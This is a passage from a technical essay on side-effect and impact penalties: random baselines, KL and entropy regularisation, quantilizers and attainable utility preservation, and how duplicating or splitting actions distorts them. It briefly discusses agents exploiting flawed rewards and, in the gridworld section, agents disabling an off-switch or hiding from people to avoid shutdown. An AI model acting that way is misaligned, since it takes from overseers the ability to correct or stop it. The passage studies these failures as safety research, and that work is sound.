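The experiments support part of this. In a 7 × 7 grid, each cell held a vase with probability 1/2, and a vase disappeared when the agent stepped on it. After training on 4,096 random recordings of 128 steps each, h rose by about the same amount whenever the agent broke a vase and stayed level otherwise, so h was roughly a count of broken vases. A second agent, trained with the penalty to reach a goal in a grid that did not always have a clear path, broke fewer vases but also reached the goal less often. In Sokoban, a puzzle whose player can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when the random player pushed a box against a wall. The method had trouble when the researchers added a clock to the observations, because h tracked the clock and rose by a constant amount at every step.

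None of these experiments varied the action list, but a formula in the paper shows what would happen. If the size term is the squared length of h, the solution is

h = (p_N − p_0) / c,

where p_0 gives the probability of each state at the start of a recording and p_N gives it after N random steps. Suppose h depends only on whether the vase in the vase room is intact. The vase starts intact, breaks with probability b at each step and stays broken. The rise in h when it breaks is then

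2 · [1 − (1 − b)^N] / c.

For N = 1 this is proportional to b. A second copy of "through" therefore raises the penalty by half, although it lowered the excess breakage. The effect shrinks with longer recordings. After 20 steps, the probability that the random robot has broken the vase is above 99 percent on all three lists, and the penalties are almost equal. This is a strength of the method, at least for damage that a random robot soon causes and can never undo.

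Long recordings don't help if the robot can undo the damage. For example, a robot at a workbench might have one vase, a tube of glue and three actions: wait, smash and mend. Smashing a broken vase or mending an intact one does nothing. Half the recordings start with an intact vase and half with a broken one, as in one of the paper's two-state examples. Smashing and mending are equally likely, so h is the same in both states and neither action is penalized. If "mend" is listed twice, the robot breaks an intact vase with probability 1/4 per step and mends a broken one with probability 1/2, so intact vases become more common over time. Mending is then penalized and smashing is not. The duplicate makes the uniform policy as "demonic" as the kintsugi master, and no choice of λ can correct this. Listing "smash" twice instead has the opposite effect.

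Averaging over all policies wouldn't have avoided the problem either. One of the four complete strategies in the two-stage vase room breaks the vase, so a uniform average again gives 1/4. Averaging over the three plans of Battigalli and colleagues gives 1/3, but a second copy of "through" would still add a plan and change the average.

### Which event came first

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) replaces the potential h with a classifier that receives two observations from the same recording, in shuffled order, and estimates the probability that each came first. Its loss on a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true order. Pairs that always occur in the same order are likely to have an irreversible sequence of actions between them. To judge an action, the method uses the states just before and just after it to estimate how likely the earlier state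 is to appear again. If the estimate is below a threshold, the method classifies the action as irreversible.

The paper uses this estimate to discourage irreversible moves during exploration and to block them during control. Besides tests in Sokoban, it reports control policies that never failed and had no side effects in synthetic tasks, even without access to the reward function.

For the plain vase room, the order of events is a better signal than h. A broken vase never becomes intact again, so the intact vase comes first in every pair, whether the action list contains "through" once or fifty times. Given enough data, the classifier gives the same result for every list.

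In the workbench example, the number of times each action is listed matters again. Among pairs of observations with one intact and one broken vase, drawn from three-observation recordings that start with an intact vase, the broken vase comes first in 10 percent on the three-entry list. This falls to 8.3 percent if the list contains "smash" twice and rises to 14.3 percent if it contains "mend" twice. With a threshold of 9 percent, the method would block smashing only on the list that contains "smash" twice.

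Lengthening the list of actions can also make a reversible action look irreversible. A guarantee in the paper assumes that the policy gives every action some minimum probability. For an agent that acts at random a fraction ε of the time, this minimum is ε divided by the number of actions on the list. Suppose that undoing an action takes one particular sequence of three moves. A fully random robot finds that sequence on the first attempt with probability 1/27 if the list has three actions, but 1/1728 if it has twelve, even if the nine additions are all copies of "wait".

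Rahaman and colleagues used a random policy, though they conceded that random actions explore complex environments poorly, and Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) criticise the method for relying on one. The natural alternative is to learn from the agent's own behaviour, but Grinsztajn and colleagues warn that the classifier can then overfit to that behaviour. For example, if an agent could mend vases but never did, its data would only show vases going from intact to broken.

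*Learning to Undo* (2025) replaces the classifier with the observed rate at which the agent returns to a state within K steps. It argues that a fixed time window hides longer routes back and that a single threshold needs retuning for each environment. The new rate is still an average over the agent's behaviour. For example, one step after smashing the vase, a robot acting at random mends it with probability 1/3 on the original workbench list, but 1/4 if the list contains "smash" twice.

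*When to Ask for Help* (2022) instead trains a reversibility classifier on labels that the agent requests. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without anyone resetting their environment, has a ground-truth check of whether a state is recoverable. Duplicating actions on the list doesn't affect this check, because whether a way back exists doesn't depend on how often a robot acting at random would find it.

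### Shorter steps

Random behaviour also depends on how often the robot makes a random choice. For example, suppose a robot is in a long corridor with a vase 3 metres ahead. It travels at 1 metre per second for 16 seconds, and each move is forwards or backwards with equal probability. Independent moves partly cancel, so after n moves of length ℓ its typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start is ℓ·√n.

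| Length of a step | Number of moves | Typical distance | Chance of reaching the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 16 | 4 m | 45 percent |
| 0.25 seconds | 64 | 2 m | 14 percent |
| 0.01 seconds | 1,600 | 0.4 m | practically zero |

Splitting each step into m independent parts divides the distance a random policy typically travels by √m. If the robot breaks the vase on reaching it, finer splitting raises the difference in breakage between a robot that deliberately breaks the vase and the random policy from 0.55 to 0.86 and then to almost 1.

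Under the arrow-of-time method, the penalty can change in the opposite direction. If a designer keeps recordings of 128 steps but shortens each step to 0.01 seconds, a recording covers only 1.28 seconds and the random robot typically strays about 11 centimetres. The robot never breaks the vase, so the recordings give h no evidence that a broken vase comes later.

New abilities hardly explain why a random robot stops reaching a vase 3 metres away when its steps are shortened. Shorter steps let the robot turn back sooner, but it can get at most 16 metres away in every row of the table. The designer can avoid the change by making the robot hold each random choice for a fixed time, such as one second. The baseline then depends on that fixed time rather than on the length of a step.

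### Random behaviour in definitions of catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also use uninformed behaviour as a reference point, but for far more capable agents. They call a policy uninformed if it contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. Their standard example is a neural network with random initial weights. *Contemporary value* is the best expected result that any uninformed policy can achieve. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between contemporary value and the value of letting a very capable agent optimise an uninformed *reward function*.

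Choosing actions at random has very different results from pursuing a randomly chosen goal. A humanoid robot with a random policy will probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A designer who proposes a "random" baseline therefore has to say whether the actions or the goals are random.

Contemporary value is a maximum over policies, so adding a copy of a policy can't change it as long as the probabilities about the environment stay the same. But Marklund and colleagues mostly have in mind cases in which those probabilities are symmetric and all uninformed policies do equally well. With symmetric probabilities, the number of duplicate actions can matter again. Suppose a robot has three buttons for "wait", "around" and "through", and the designer doesn't know which is which. Each button breaks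 the vase with probability 1/3. If the designer adds a fourth button and knows that it duplicates the third, the probability is still 1/3 for every button. If the designer knows only that two of the four buttons mean "through", and treats all arrangements as equally likely, the probability is 1/2 for every button. Gyenis and Rédei distinguished between converting the old probabilities, as in the first case, and assigning new uniform ones, as in the second.

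In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the same three researchers use a different pair of reference values, neither of which involves random actions. Baseline value is the value the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. That case has its own transition probabilities, outside the action list, so copying or branching the agent's actions can't affect it. Orthogonal value is the expected value of a sequence of states that is unrelated to the designer's preferences and drawn from the simplest possible distribution, the one with the shortest program.

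One very simple distribution is uniform over *states*. In the video game Minecraft, a uniformly random arrangement of blocks would almost certainly contain none of the buildings a player had made, which is why the researchers regard a fall to orthogonal value as catastrophic. In the vase room, a uniform draw from the four states gives a broken vase with probability 1/2, whatever the action list. But if the designer divides "broken" into "cracked in two" and "shattered", there are six states and the probability is 2/3. The probability now depends on how the states are described instead of how the actions are described. The researchers acknowledge that the simplest distribution similarly depends on the programming language, but they expect the choice to matter only for contrived languages.

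### Only the distinct outcomes can count

An action's *outcome* is the full probability distribution it produces over next physical states and rewards. If a rule computes a baseline from the list of actions, and neither relabelling nor cloning actions ever changes the result, then the result can depend only on the set of distinct outcomes. The rule must therefore ignore the actions' labels and how many actions produce each outcome.

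To prove this, suppose two lists offer the same distinct outcomes, perhaps with different numbers of copies. We can delete surplus copies from each list, one at a time, until every outcome appears once. Each deletion reverses a cloning, so it doesn't change the rule's result. The shortened lists differ at most in their labels, and relabelling doesn't change the result either. The rule must therefore give the same result for both original lists.

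Uniform choice over entries fails because it depends on how many times the list repeats each outcome. A rule can still be one that ignores repeats, such as using the worst available outcome or giving equal weight to each distinct outcome. The argument doesn't apply if the designer marks one entry as the no-op or gives each entry a weight, as quantilizers (agents that sample from the better part of a given distribution) require, because the list then contains information beyond the outcomes.

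The obvious way to fix a random baseline is to give equal weight to distinct outcomes. The designer replaces any menus that take no time with a single list, merges identical entries, and then averages. In the vase room this gives 1/3 under all three descriptions. Baram and colleagues tested their version of merging in a grid of four rooms, with the agent starting at the bottom right, the goal at the top left and n copies of "right" on the action list. If the other moves are up, down and left, a uniform policy goes left with probability 1/(n + 3), which is 1/4 with one copy of "right" and 1/13 with ten. After merging, the probability is always 1/4.

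Merging still misses one kind of redescription. A robot that can randomise can already toss a coin to decide whether to go around or through. If we add this to the three-action list as a fourth entry, merging keeps it because its outcome differs from the other three. The random robot then breaks the vase with probability 3/8. To prevent this, the rule would also have to delete every entry whose outcome is a mixture of the others' outcomes.

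### Near-duplicates

Physical actions are rarely exact copies of each other. Suppose the robot can go through the vase along two paths a millimetre apart, which leave the shards in slightly different places. The outcomes are distinct, so merging keeps both actions and b is 1/2. As the gap between the paths shrinks, b stays at 1/2, then drops to 1/3 when the gap is exactly zero. With k slightly different paths through the vase, b is k/(k + 2), the same as with k exact copies before the repair.

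Baram and colleagues' method helps somewhat if the world is noisy. It estimates which actions could have produced an observed transition, and one version has an adjustable threshold for treating actions as equivalent. If two paths scatter shards over overlapping areas, the method can treat them as partly redundant. But the overlap depends on the noise, and the method does not treat two paths as redundant if their results never coincide, even if nobody would care about the difference.

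The designer could instead merge any two outcomes that are close enough, say within a centimetre. This requires a way to measure the distance between states, and two outcomes can each be close to a third without being close to each other. If the robot's possible paths run from "around" to "through" in steps of a centimetre, merging each with its neighbour puts them all in one group.

Another option is to compare outcomes only on the features that matter. If these are the robot's position and the condition of the vase, the millimetre of difference no longer counts and b is 1/3. If only the vase matters, "wait" and "around" merge and b is 1/2. If only the robot's position matters, "around" and "through" merge, and splitting their weight equally makes b 1/4. These are the same three values that the three original lists gave.

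A smoother rule avoids the jump. In one example, a 2-metre line is centred on the vase, which covers the middle metre. The robot has three paths, which cross the line at its centre and 0.8 metres to either side. The rule picks a random point on the line and sends the robot along the path that crosses nearest to it, so the robot breaks the vase 40 percent of the time. Adding an exact copy of the middle path changes nothing, because the two copies share the same stretch of the line. Adding a path 10 centimetres to the right of the centre raises the figure only to 42.5 percent, whereas giving every path equal weight would raise it from 1/3 to 1/2.

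This rule is invariant under cloning and changes little when near-duplicates appear, but the designer must decide how to measure distance between outcomes and what to spread evenly. If the robot stands 1 metre from the line and the rule picks a random heading instead of a random point, the 40 percent becomes 43 percent because, as in Bertrand's chord problem, the answer depends on which quantity is spread evenly.

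## Penalties for departing from a reference policy

A designer can specify how likely each action should be and penalise the robot for departing from those probabilities, instead of working out which actions count as distinct. The probabilities form a *reference policy*, which might come from recordings of people doing the task or from an earlier version of the same model. Developers who train chatbots on human ratings already use such a penalty, as Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan note in *Correlated Proxies* (2024).

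### Entropy and relative entropy

The *entropy* of a policy π measures how evenly it spreads its choices:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) · log₂ π(a).

A robot that chooses among three actions with equal probability has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and one that always takes the same action has an entropy of zero. *Entropy regularisation* adds τ·H(π) to the reward, where H(π) is the entropy of the robot's policy π and τ is a weight called the temperature.

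*Relative entropy*, or KL divergence, compares a policy π with a reference policy ρ:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) · log₂ [π(a)/ρ(a)].

The KL divergence of the robot's policy π from the reference policy ρ is zero if the two policies agree, grows as the robot favours actions that are rare under ρ, and is infinite if the robot takes an action that ρ never takes. If ρ is uniform over n actions, the divergence is log₂ n − H(π), where H(π) is the entropy of π. For a single choice from a fixed list, rewarding entropy therefore leads to the same behaviour as penalising departure from a uniform reference.

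As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out, a penalty for departing from a reference policy limits how much a policy changes, but not the direction of the change. With a uniform reference policy on the three-action list in the vase room, always going around and always going through both incur a penalty of 1.58 bits. The penalty favors sparing the vase only if the reference policy goes around more often than through.

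### Copies that share their probability

Suppose that "through" appears twice and the reference is uniform over the four entries. The robot can go through every time and toss a coin to choose the copy. Each copy then has probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 under the reference, so the penalty for going through is 1 bit. The penalty for going around is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The two routes had equal penalties on the old list, but now the route that breaks the vase has the lower one, and raising λ widens the gap.

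If the two copies instead share the original probability of 1/3, each gets 1/6, and a robot that tosses a coin to choose between them again has a penalty of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A robot that has to pick one copy would have a penalty of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. The shares don't have to be equal. If the copies have reference probabilities p₁ and p₂, the robot can go through with the smallest penalty by choosing between them in the same proportions, and that penalty depends only on p₁ + p₂. Cloning therefore doesn't change the penalty if the copies share their old probability and the robot may randomise between them.

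The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the same result. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models, uses the standard solution, in which the probability of an option x is proportional to

ρ(x) · exp(reward of x / β),

where β is the weight of the penalty, here with natural logarithms. Two copies with the same reward contribute (p₁ + p₂) · exp(reward/β), which is what the single action contributed. With β = 1, and counting only the first step, the robot goes through the vase 44 percent of the time on the three-action list. A new uniform reference on four entries raises this to 61 percent, but if the copies share the old probability it stays at 44 percent.

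Halpern and Koller found the same pattern in probabilistic inference. The maximum entropy rule is equivalent to updating a uniform distribution by relative entropy, and they show that the rule depends on vocabulary only because it starts from a uniform distribution.

Reference probabilities also help with near-duplicates. Suppose a designer has recordings of people crossing the room, and one person in twenty knocks over the vase. If an engineer lists two paths through the vase that are a millimetre apart, the recordings still give the pair a total probability of one in twenty, so nobody has to decide whether the two paths are the same action.

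### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed another use for a reference policy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from the top n percent of actions in a given distribution, ranked by expected utility. The distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. The method limits how much more likely the agent can make any action than it is under that distribution, without subtracting anything from the agent's reward.

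Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines quantilization precisely. A quantilizer ranks the actions by utility and keeps those with the highest utility until their total probability under the base distribution D reaches q. If an action would take the total past q, the quantilizer keeps only the part of its probability that fits. It then divides the kept probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No action's new probability Q(a) can therefore exceed D(a)/q.

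Taylor's cost bound follows in one line. If each action has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

An agent that samples from the top 10 percent therefore has an expected cost of at most ten times that of the base distribution. Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better trade-off if nothing else is known about the cost. In the worst case, all the hidden cost falls on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. For a given limit on that factor, an agent gains the most utility by raising the probabilities of the best actions to the limit, as a quantilizer does.

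In the vase room, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 ranks "through" first, "around" second and "wait" last. On the three-action list, "through" has 1/3 of the base probability and "around" fills the remaining 1/6 of the top half, so the robot breaks the vase with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The table gives the results for other reference policies, with each complete route counted as one choice.

| Reference | Chance that the reference breaks the vase | KL cost of always going through | Chance that the quantilizer breaks the vase |
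|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions, equal weights | 1/3 | 1.58 bits | 2/3 |
| Four actions, equal weights | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Four actions, copies share 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.58 bits | 2/3 |
| Two stages, equal weights at each menu | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/2 |

Taylor's bound holds in every row, since the quantilizer never breaks the vase more than twice as often as the reference. But on the second list the reference breaks the vase with probability 1/2, so the robot could break it every time and still satisfy the bound. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that the method depends strongly on how the designer specifies the distribution.

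In the discussion of the LessWrong post *explained simply quantilizers*, a parent raised the cloning problem. The parent's children earn points for trying new foods and argue about which trivial changes make an old food new. The parent asked whether a superintelligence could similarly generate thousands of trivial variations of a dangerous action. Another commenter replied that a quantilizer samples from a learned approximation of what people or other trusted agents do. This is a good answer as long as the samples really come from that distribution, because inventing new names for a dangerous action doesn't make a person more likely to take it. If the AI itself writes the list of candidates and each candidate gets equal weight, the parent's worry is justified.

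Carey shows that the bound also needs an upper limit on how much *better* an action can be than its measured utility suggests. Without one, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. Carey also points out that when actions form a continuum, each individual action can have base probability zero, so an agent that always picks the same action has no guarantee. This is the limiting case of the problem facing the robot that has to stick to one copy.

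Carey tested quantilizers on three video-game and simulated-robot tasks with flawed rewards, such as one that rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents that maximised the flawed reward. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01.

### A bonus that grows with the list

Entropy regularisation is convenient because it needs no reference data, but its scale depends on the number of actions. In *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space*, Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024) define the *range* of a regulariser as the difference between its largest and smallest possible values. For entropy, and for KL divergence from a uniform policy, the range is log n for n actions. They argue that the amount of regularisation shouldn't depend on the action list, just as the best policy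 shouldn't depend on whether a robot's acceleration is measured in metres per second squared or feet per minute squared.

Their toy problem has n + 1 paths to the end. At the first menu, the agent can finish directly or go to a second menu with n actions, all of which finish. Both first choices earn the same reward, the second menu earns nothing, and there is no discounting. But an agent that chooses evenly at the second menu collects an entropy bonus worth τ·log n, which makes going there more attractive. The probability of finishing directly is

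exp(r/τ) / [exp(r/τ) + n · exp(r/τ)] = 1/(n + 1).

With two actions on the second menu this is 1/3, and with nine it is 1/10.

Mohammadpour and colleagues correct this by dividing the regulariser by its range, which they call *decoupling*. When the regulariser is entropy, the temperature at a menu of n actions becomes τ/log n. The second menu is then worth τ however many actions it has, so the agent finishes directly with probability 1/3 whenever that menu has at least two actions.

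They tested the method in several settings:

- In a grid with n dimensions, the agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one and lost a point for every step. With a fixed temperature, the ordinary entropy-regularised agent took extremely long to reach the goal beyond six dimensions. The decoupled agent stayed fairly close to the shortest path.
- On the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, decoupling at a fixed temperature left performance no worse and often improved it, although the agents remained sensitive to the range of the actions.
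- In a drug-design task, the agent built molecules by adding fragments. The ordinary agent favoured partial molecules to which it could add many different fragments. The decoupled agent achieved a higher median reward and found many different high-quality molecules.

Decoupling does not remove the effect of cloning. If three actions have equal Q-values, an entropy-regularised agent chooses each with probability 1/3. If one of them is listed twice, each of the four entries gets probability 1/4, so the duplicated outcome gets 1/2 in total. Decoupling only changes the temperature, which has no effect when the Q-values are equal.

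Decoupling also makes the agent's behavior depend on branching, that is, on how the designer arranges the same paths into menus. If all the paths in the toy problem are on one menu, both the ordinary and the decoupled agent finish directly with probability 1/(n + 1). If the paths are split across two menus, the ordinary agent's probability stays the same, but the decoupled agent's becomes 1/3. With nine actions on the second menu, that is a rise from 1/10 to 1/3. Whether 1/(n + 1) is a fault depends on the paths. If they lead to different outcomes, an even spread over outcomes requires 1/(n + 1). If the n other paths are copies of one path, an even spread over the two outcomes would give 1/2, so both 1/(n + 1) and 1/3 are too low.

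### The red bus and the blue bus

Economists know the cloning problem from a standard example. A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in color. Under the choice axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, a new option can't change the ratio between the probabilities of two old ones, so the car and the red bus stay equally likely. The blue bus is as good as the red one, so all three options are equally likely. The chance of driving therefore falls to 1/3, although one would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time.

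An entropy-regularised agent follows the same rule, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). Researchers who model human behaviour call this Boltzmann rationality, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that it is an instance of Luce's axiom.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people behave this way. Participants saw a grid with an obstacle and equally short paths around it. With one path on each side, 47.5 percent of those who chose a short path went left. A second group saw two extra paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23 percent, but it was 41 percent. The second group had only 37 people, but the difference from the prediction was statistically significant.

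The alternative model, LESS, divides each path's weight, exp(reward), by a measure of how many similar paths there are. Three near-identical paths on the right then share roughly the weight of one. LESS predicted 47.5 percent, which did not differ significantly from the observed share. A reference policy learned from people is therefore less likely to be distorted by cloning than one computed by formula from a list.

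The same dependence affected a robot arm that learned from demonstrations how people wanted it to carry a coffee mug. The robot interpreted each demonstration by comparing it with a sample of other possible movements. When people showed it how to keep the mug away from a laptop, and the samples contained 100 movements or fewer, its conclusions varied more from sample to sample under the Boltzmann model than under LESS. But they varied more under LESS when the robot learned from all twelve participants' demonstrations at once.

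LESS needs a list of features to judge similarity. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that if those features leave out a difference that people see between all the options, people's choices could still approach the Boltzmann pattern.

Baram and colleagues instead compute the entropy bonus over next states, after adding up the probabilities of an action's copies. In the vase room, two copies of "through" therefore get the same bonus as one action, and with equal Q-values the three outcomes each have probability 1/3. In their four-room grid, a standard entropy-regularised agent stopped reaching the goal on the far left as the number of copies of "right" increased, while the corrected agent still reached it. With 35 copies, the corrected agent's choices were far from uniform over the listed actions.

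They also tried compound actions, replacing the action list in several Atari games with all sequences of two actions, many of which have the same effect. The standard agent often gained nothing from the longer list. The corrected agent did as well as the standard agent or better, sometimes by a wide margin. On simulated robots, the correction helped when rewards were rare and made little difference when they were frequent.

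### Choices in sequence

KL divergence has a *chain rule* that makes it easy to check for branching. The cost of a complete plan equals the cost of the first choice plus the expected cost of the later ones. In the two-stage vase room,

KL(plan) = KL(first menu) + π(move) · KL(second menu).

If the reference keeps its old probabilities, it moves with probability 2/3 and then goes through with probability 1/2. A policy that always goes through incurs a penalty of log₂ (3/2), or 0.58 bits, at the first menu and 1 bit at the second, for the same total of 1.58 bits. If the designer instead makes the reference uniform at each menu, the total is 2 bits. The chain rule also applies only if both menus have the same weight, so the designer must not discount the second one when the extra stage takes no time.

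Quantilizers have no such rule. With the old probabilities and q = 1/2, a robot that quantilizes each menu separately always chooses "move", which fills the top half of the first menu, and then always goes through. It breaks the vase with probability 1, compared with 2/3 if it quantilized complete plans. The bound also weakens from 1/q to 1/q² for two menus, and to 1/q^T for T menus. MIRI likewise warns in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Carey avoids the problem by treating a whole policy as one action. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version for choosing policies over many steps, with a polynomial-time algorithm.

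Refining the action space is harder to handle. Suppose the robot in the long corridor has a reference policy that moves forwards or backwards with equal probability. Always going forwards diverges from this reference by 1 bit per move, so 16 seconds of it adds up to 16 bits with one-second moves and 64 bits with quarter-second moves. Dividing λ by four restores the original penalty. Alternatively, the reference can keep its old behaviour by choosing a direction once per second and holding it. The total is then 16 bits again, but turning round halfway through a second has probability zero under this reference, so the penalty for it is infinite. The old probabilities do not determine how much weight the reference should give to options that did not exist before.

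### Continuous actions

For continuous actions, the sum in the definition of entropy becomes an integral, −∫ p(x) · log₂ p(x) dx, whose value depends on the units used to measure the action. Recording a movement in centimetres instead of metres adds log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, to the entropy of every policy. This doesn't change which policy is best for a single choice, but an agent with an undiscounted entropy bonus gains 6.64 bits more from every additional choice.

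Mohammadpour and colleagues found a practical example in a popular method that automatically adjusts the temperature until the policy reaches a target entropy. The method sets this target to minus the number of action dimensions. If the action has one dimension and can only range from −0.005 to 0.005, even a uniform policy has less entropy than the target of −1. When a narrow range made the target unreachable in their experiments, the temperature became very high and learning failed.

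Jaynes proposed a general remedy in the 1960s. In the entropy formula, he replaced log p(x) with log(p(x)/m(x)), where m is a *background measure* that describes how densely equally weighted possibilities lie along the continuum. Changing coordinates multiplies p and m by the same stretching factor, which cancels in the ratio. If m is a probability distribution, the new entropy is minus the KL divergence of p from m, so this is the same remedy as letting copies share their old probability.

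The designer can record the robot's heading as an angle or as a crossing point. A background measure that is uniform over angles puts 59 percent of its weight on headings that hit the vase, so the smallest penalty for a policy that always hits the vase is log₂ (1/0.59), or 0.76 bits. Converting this measure into crossing points leaves the penalty at 0.76 bits, but starting again with a uniform measure over crossing points raises it to 1 bit. Halpern and Koller note that symmetries determine the measure uniquely in some cases, which is the idea behind Jaynes's transformation groups. In other cases, the designer has to choose it.

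### Penalising actions or visited states

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that comparing actions is often the wrong way to measure departure from a reference policy. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, the reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy chose similar actions, but it left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare *occupancy measures*, which record the share of discounted time a policy spends in each state, or taking each action in each state.

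Their penalty is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which punishes behaviour that is rare under the reference more severely than KL divergence does. They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the reference policy, provided that the policy does nothing the reference never does. If r is the correlation between the flawed and the true reward under the reference policy, and each improvement is in units of that reward's standard deviation, then

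true improvement ≥ (1/r) · [flawed-reward improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

They also state that almost no penalty on action distributions can give such a guarantee.

In the diabetes simulation, the reference policy had a true reward of −72,600, while an agent with no penalty got −599,000. With the best weight, a KL penalty on actions gave −73,400, no better than the reference, but a chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave −47,600. Penalties on states and actions also did better than penalties on actions alone in simulations of traffic and a pandemic and in a small grid world. The two kinds of penalty coincide for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

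Limiting the change in an agent's actions has some effect on which states it visits. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, uses a KL limit in every state to bound the shift in visited states, and notes that many training pipelines now omit the KL term for efficiency. But such a bound weakens with every step. If the limit is 0.02 (with natural logarithms), the total difference between the two policies' distributions over states can grow by up to √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2 per step. After ten steps the bound reaches 2, the largest difference possible, so it no longer restricts which states the agent visits.

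A penalty on visited states alone has the advantage that copying or renaming actions can't change it, as long as the reference policy's physical behaviour stays the same. The bound by Laidlaw and colleagues covers this version only when the reward doesn't depend on the action. In their tests with the chi-squared penalty, leaving out actions gave worse results on the traffic and diabetes tasks but better results on the pandemic task.

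However, the penalty now depends on how the designer describes states. Suppose the reference policy cracks the vase a sixth of the time and shatters it a sixth of the time, while the robot always shatters it. If "broken" is a single state, the KL divergence between the final states is 1.58 bits. If the designer distinguishes cracked from shattered, it is 2.58 bits. If the reference policy picks actions at random from the list, listing "through" twice still changes how often it breaks the vase, and therefore the penalty.

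Occupancy penalties also require good estimates of how often each policy visits each state. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a max-min approach to the same problem and also relies on such estimates.

Even with such estimates, there may be no suitable weight λ. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in four grid worlds: a safe starting policy, one that exploited the flawed reward, and one trained on the true reward. It then checked whether any positive λ would rank the true-reward policy above the other two. With a KL penalty on occupancy and one common way of randomising actions, such a λ existed for all ten training runs in one grid world and for none in the other three. As in the vase room, the penalty can work only if the exploiting policy departs further from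 the reference than the true-reward policy. Even then, a λ large enough to rule out the exploit may also rank the true-reward policy below the starting policy.

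## Attainable utility preservation and the no-op action

Attainable utility preservation, the impact penalty that Turner devised, compares every other action with the no-op, whereas a reference policy gives every action a weight. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) assume that designers will often get a reward function wrong and correct it later. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment. Broken equipment makes many other goals harder to achieve too, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

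The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which need not include the right one. With ∅ for the no-op and Qᵢ for the Q-value under the i-th auxiliary goal,

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Each term compares two futures. In one the agent takes action a and then pursues goal i as well as it can, and in the other it does nothing for one step and then does the same. The agent's reward becomes

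R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

The scale is either the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), if the auxiliary rewards are never negative, or the penalty of some mild action that the designer picks. Because the penalty is divided by the scale, doubling all the auxiliary rewards doesn't change the result. Adding a constant to them changes it only with the first scale. With that scale, λ is also the amount subtracted from the reward when all auxiliary values fall to zero, because the penalty then equals the scale. This happens if reaching the goal ends the episode, so a reward of 1 shrinks to 1 − λ. In the experiments, agents with λ above 1 never went to the goal.

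The absolute value penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that expects people to switch it off can achieve more of its auxiliary goals by hiding from them, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in five small grids, where the agent could move in four directions or do nothing. The agent observed the reward of 1 for the task but not the deduction of 2 for the side effect.

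- In *Options*, the direct path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner for good.
- In *Damage*, it runs into a pacing human.
- In *Correction*, an off-switch ends the episode after two steps unless the agent disables it.
- In *Offset*, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and should not put it back afterwards.
- In *Interference*, the agent should not stop a pallet that is on its way to a human.

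The last two tasks check for bad incentives that a penalty can create, so an agent with no penalty passes both. Each trial used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. The learning curves show averages over 50 trials.

| Agent | Tasks failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |
| Full method, with planning | none |
| Learned, one-step comparison | Correction |
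| Starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference |
| Inaction baseline | Offset |
| Penalty on losses only | Correction |
| Relative reachability | Correction, Offset |

The one-step version fails *Correction* because its no-op lasts only one step. After waiting once, the agent could still disable the switch on the next move, so disabling it now looks almost the same as waiting. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with actual shutdown. The planning version fixes this by following both the action and the no-op with more no-ops, up to the ninth time step. It therefore relies on the no-op label many times per decision instead of once.

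Five random goals were enough, even though they contained no information about crates or humans. Turner and colleagues infer that the values of different goals are correlated. Otherwise, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

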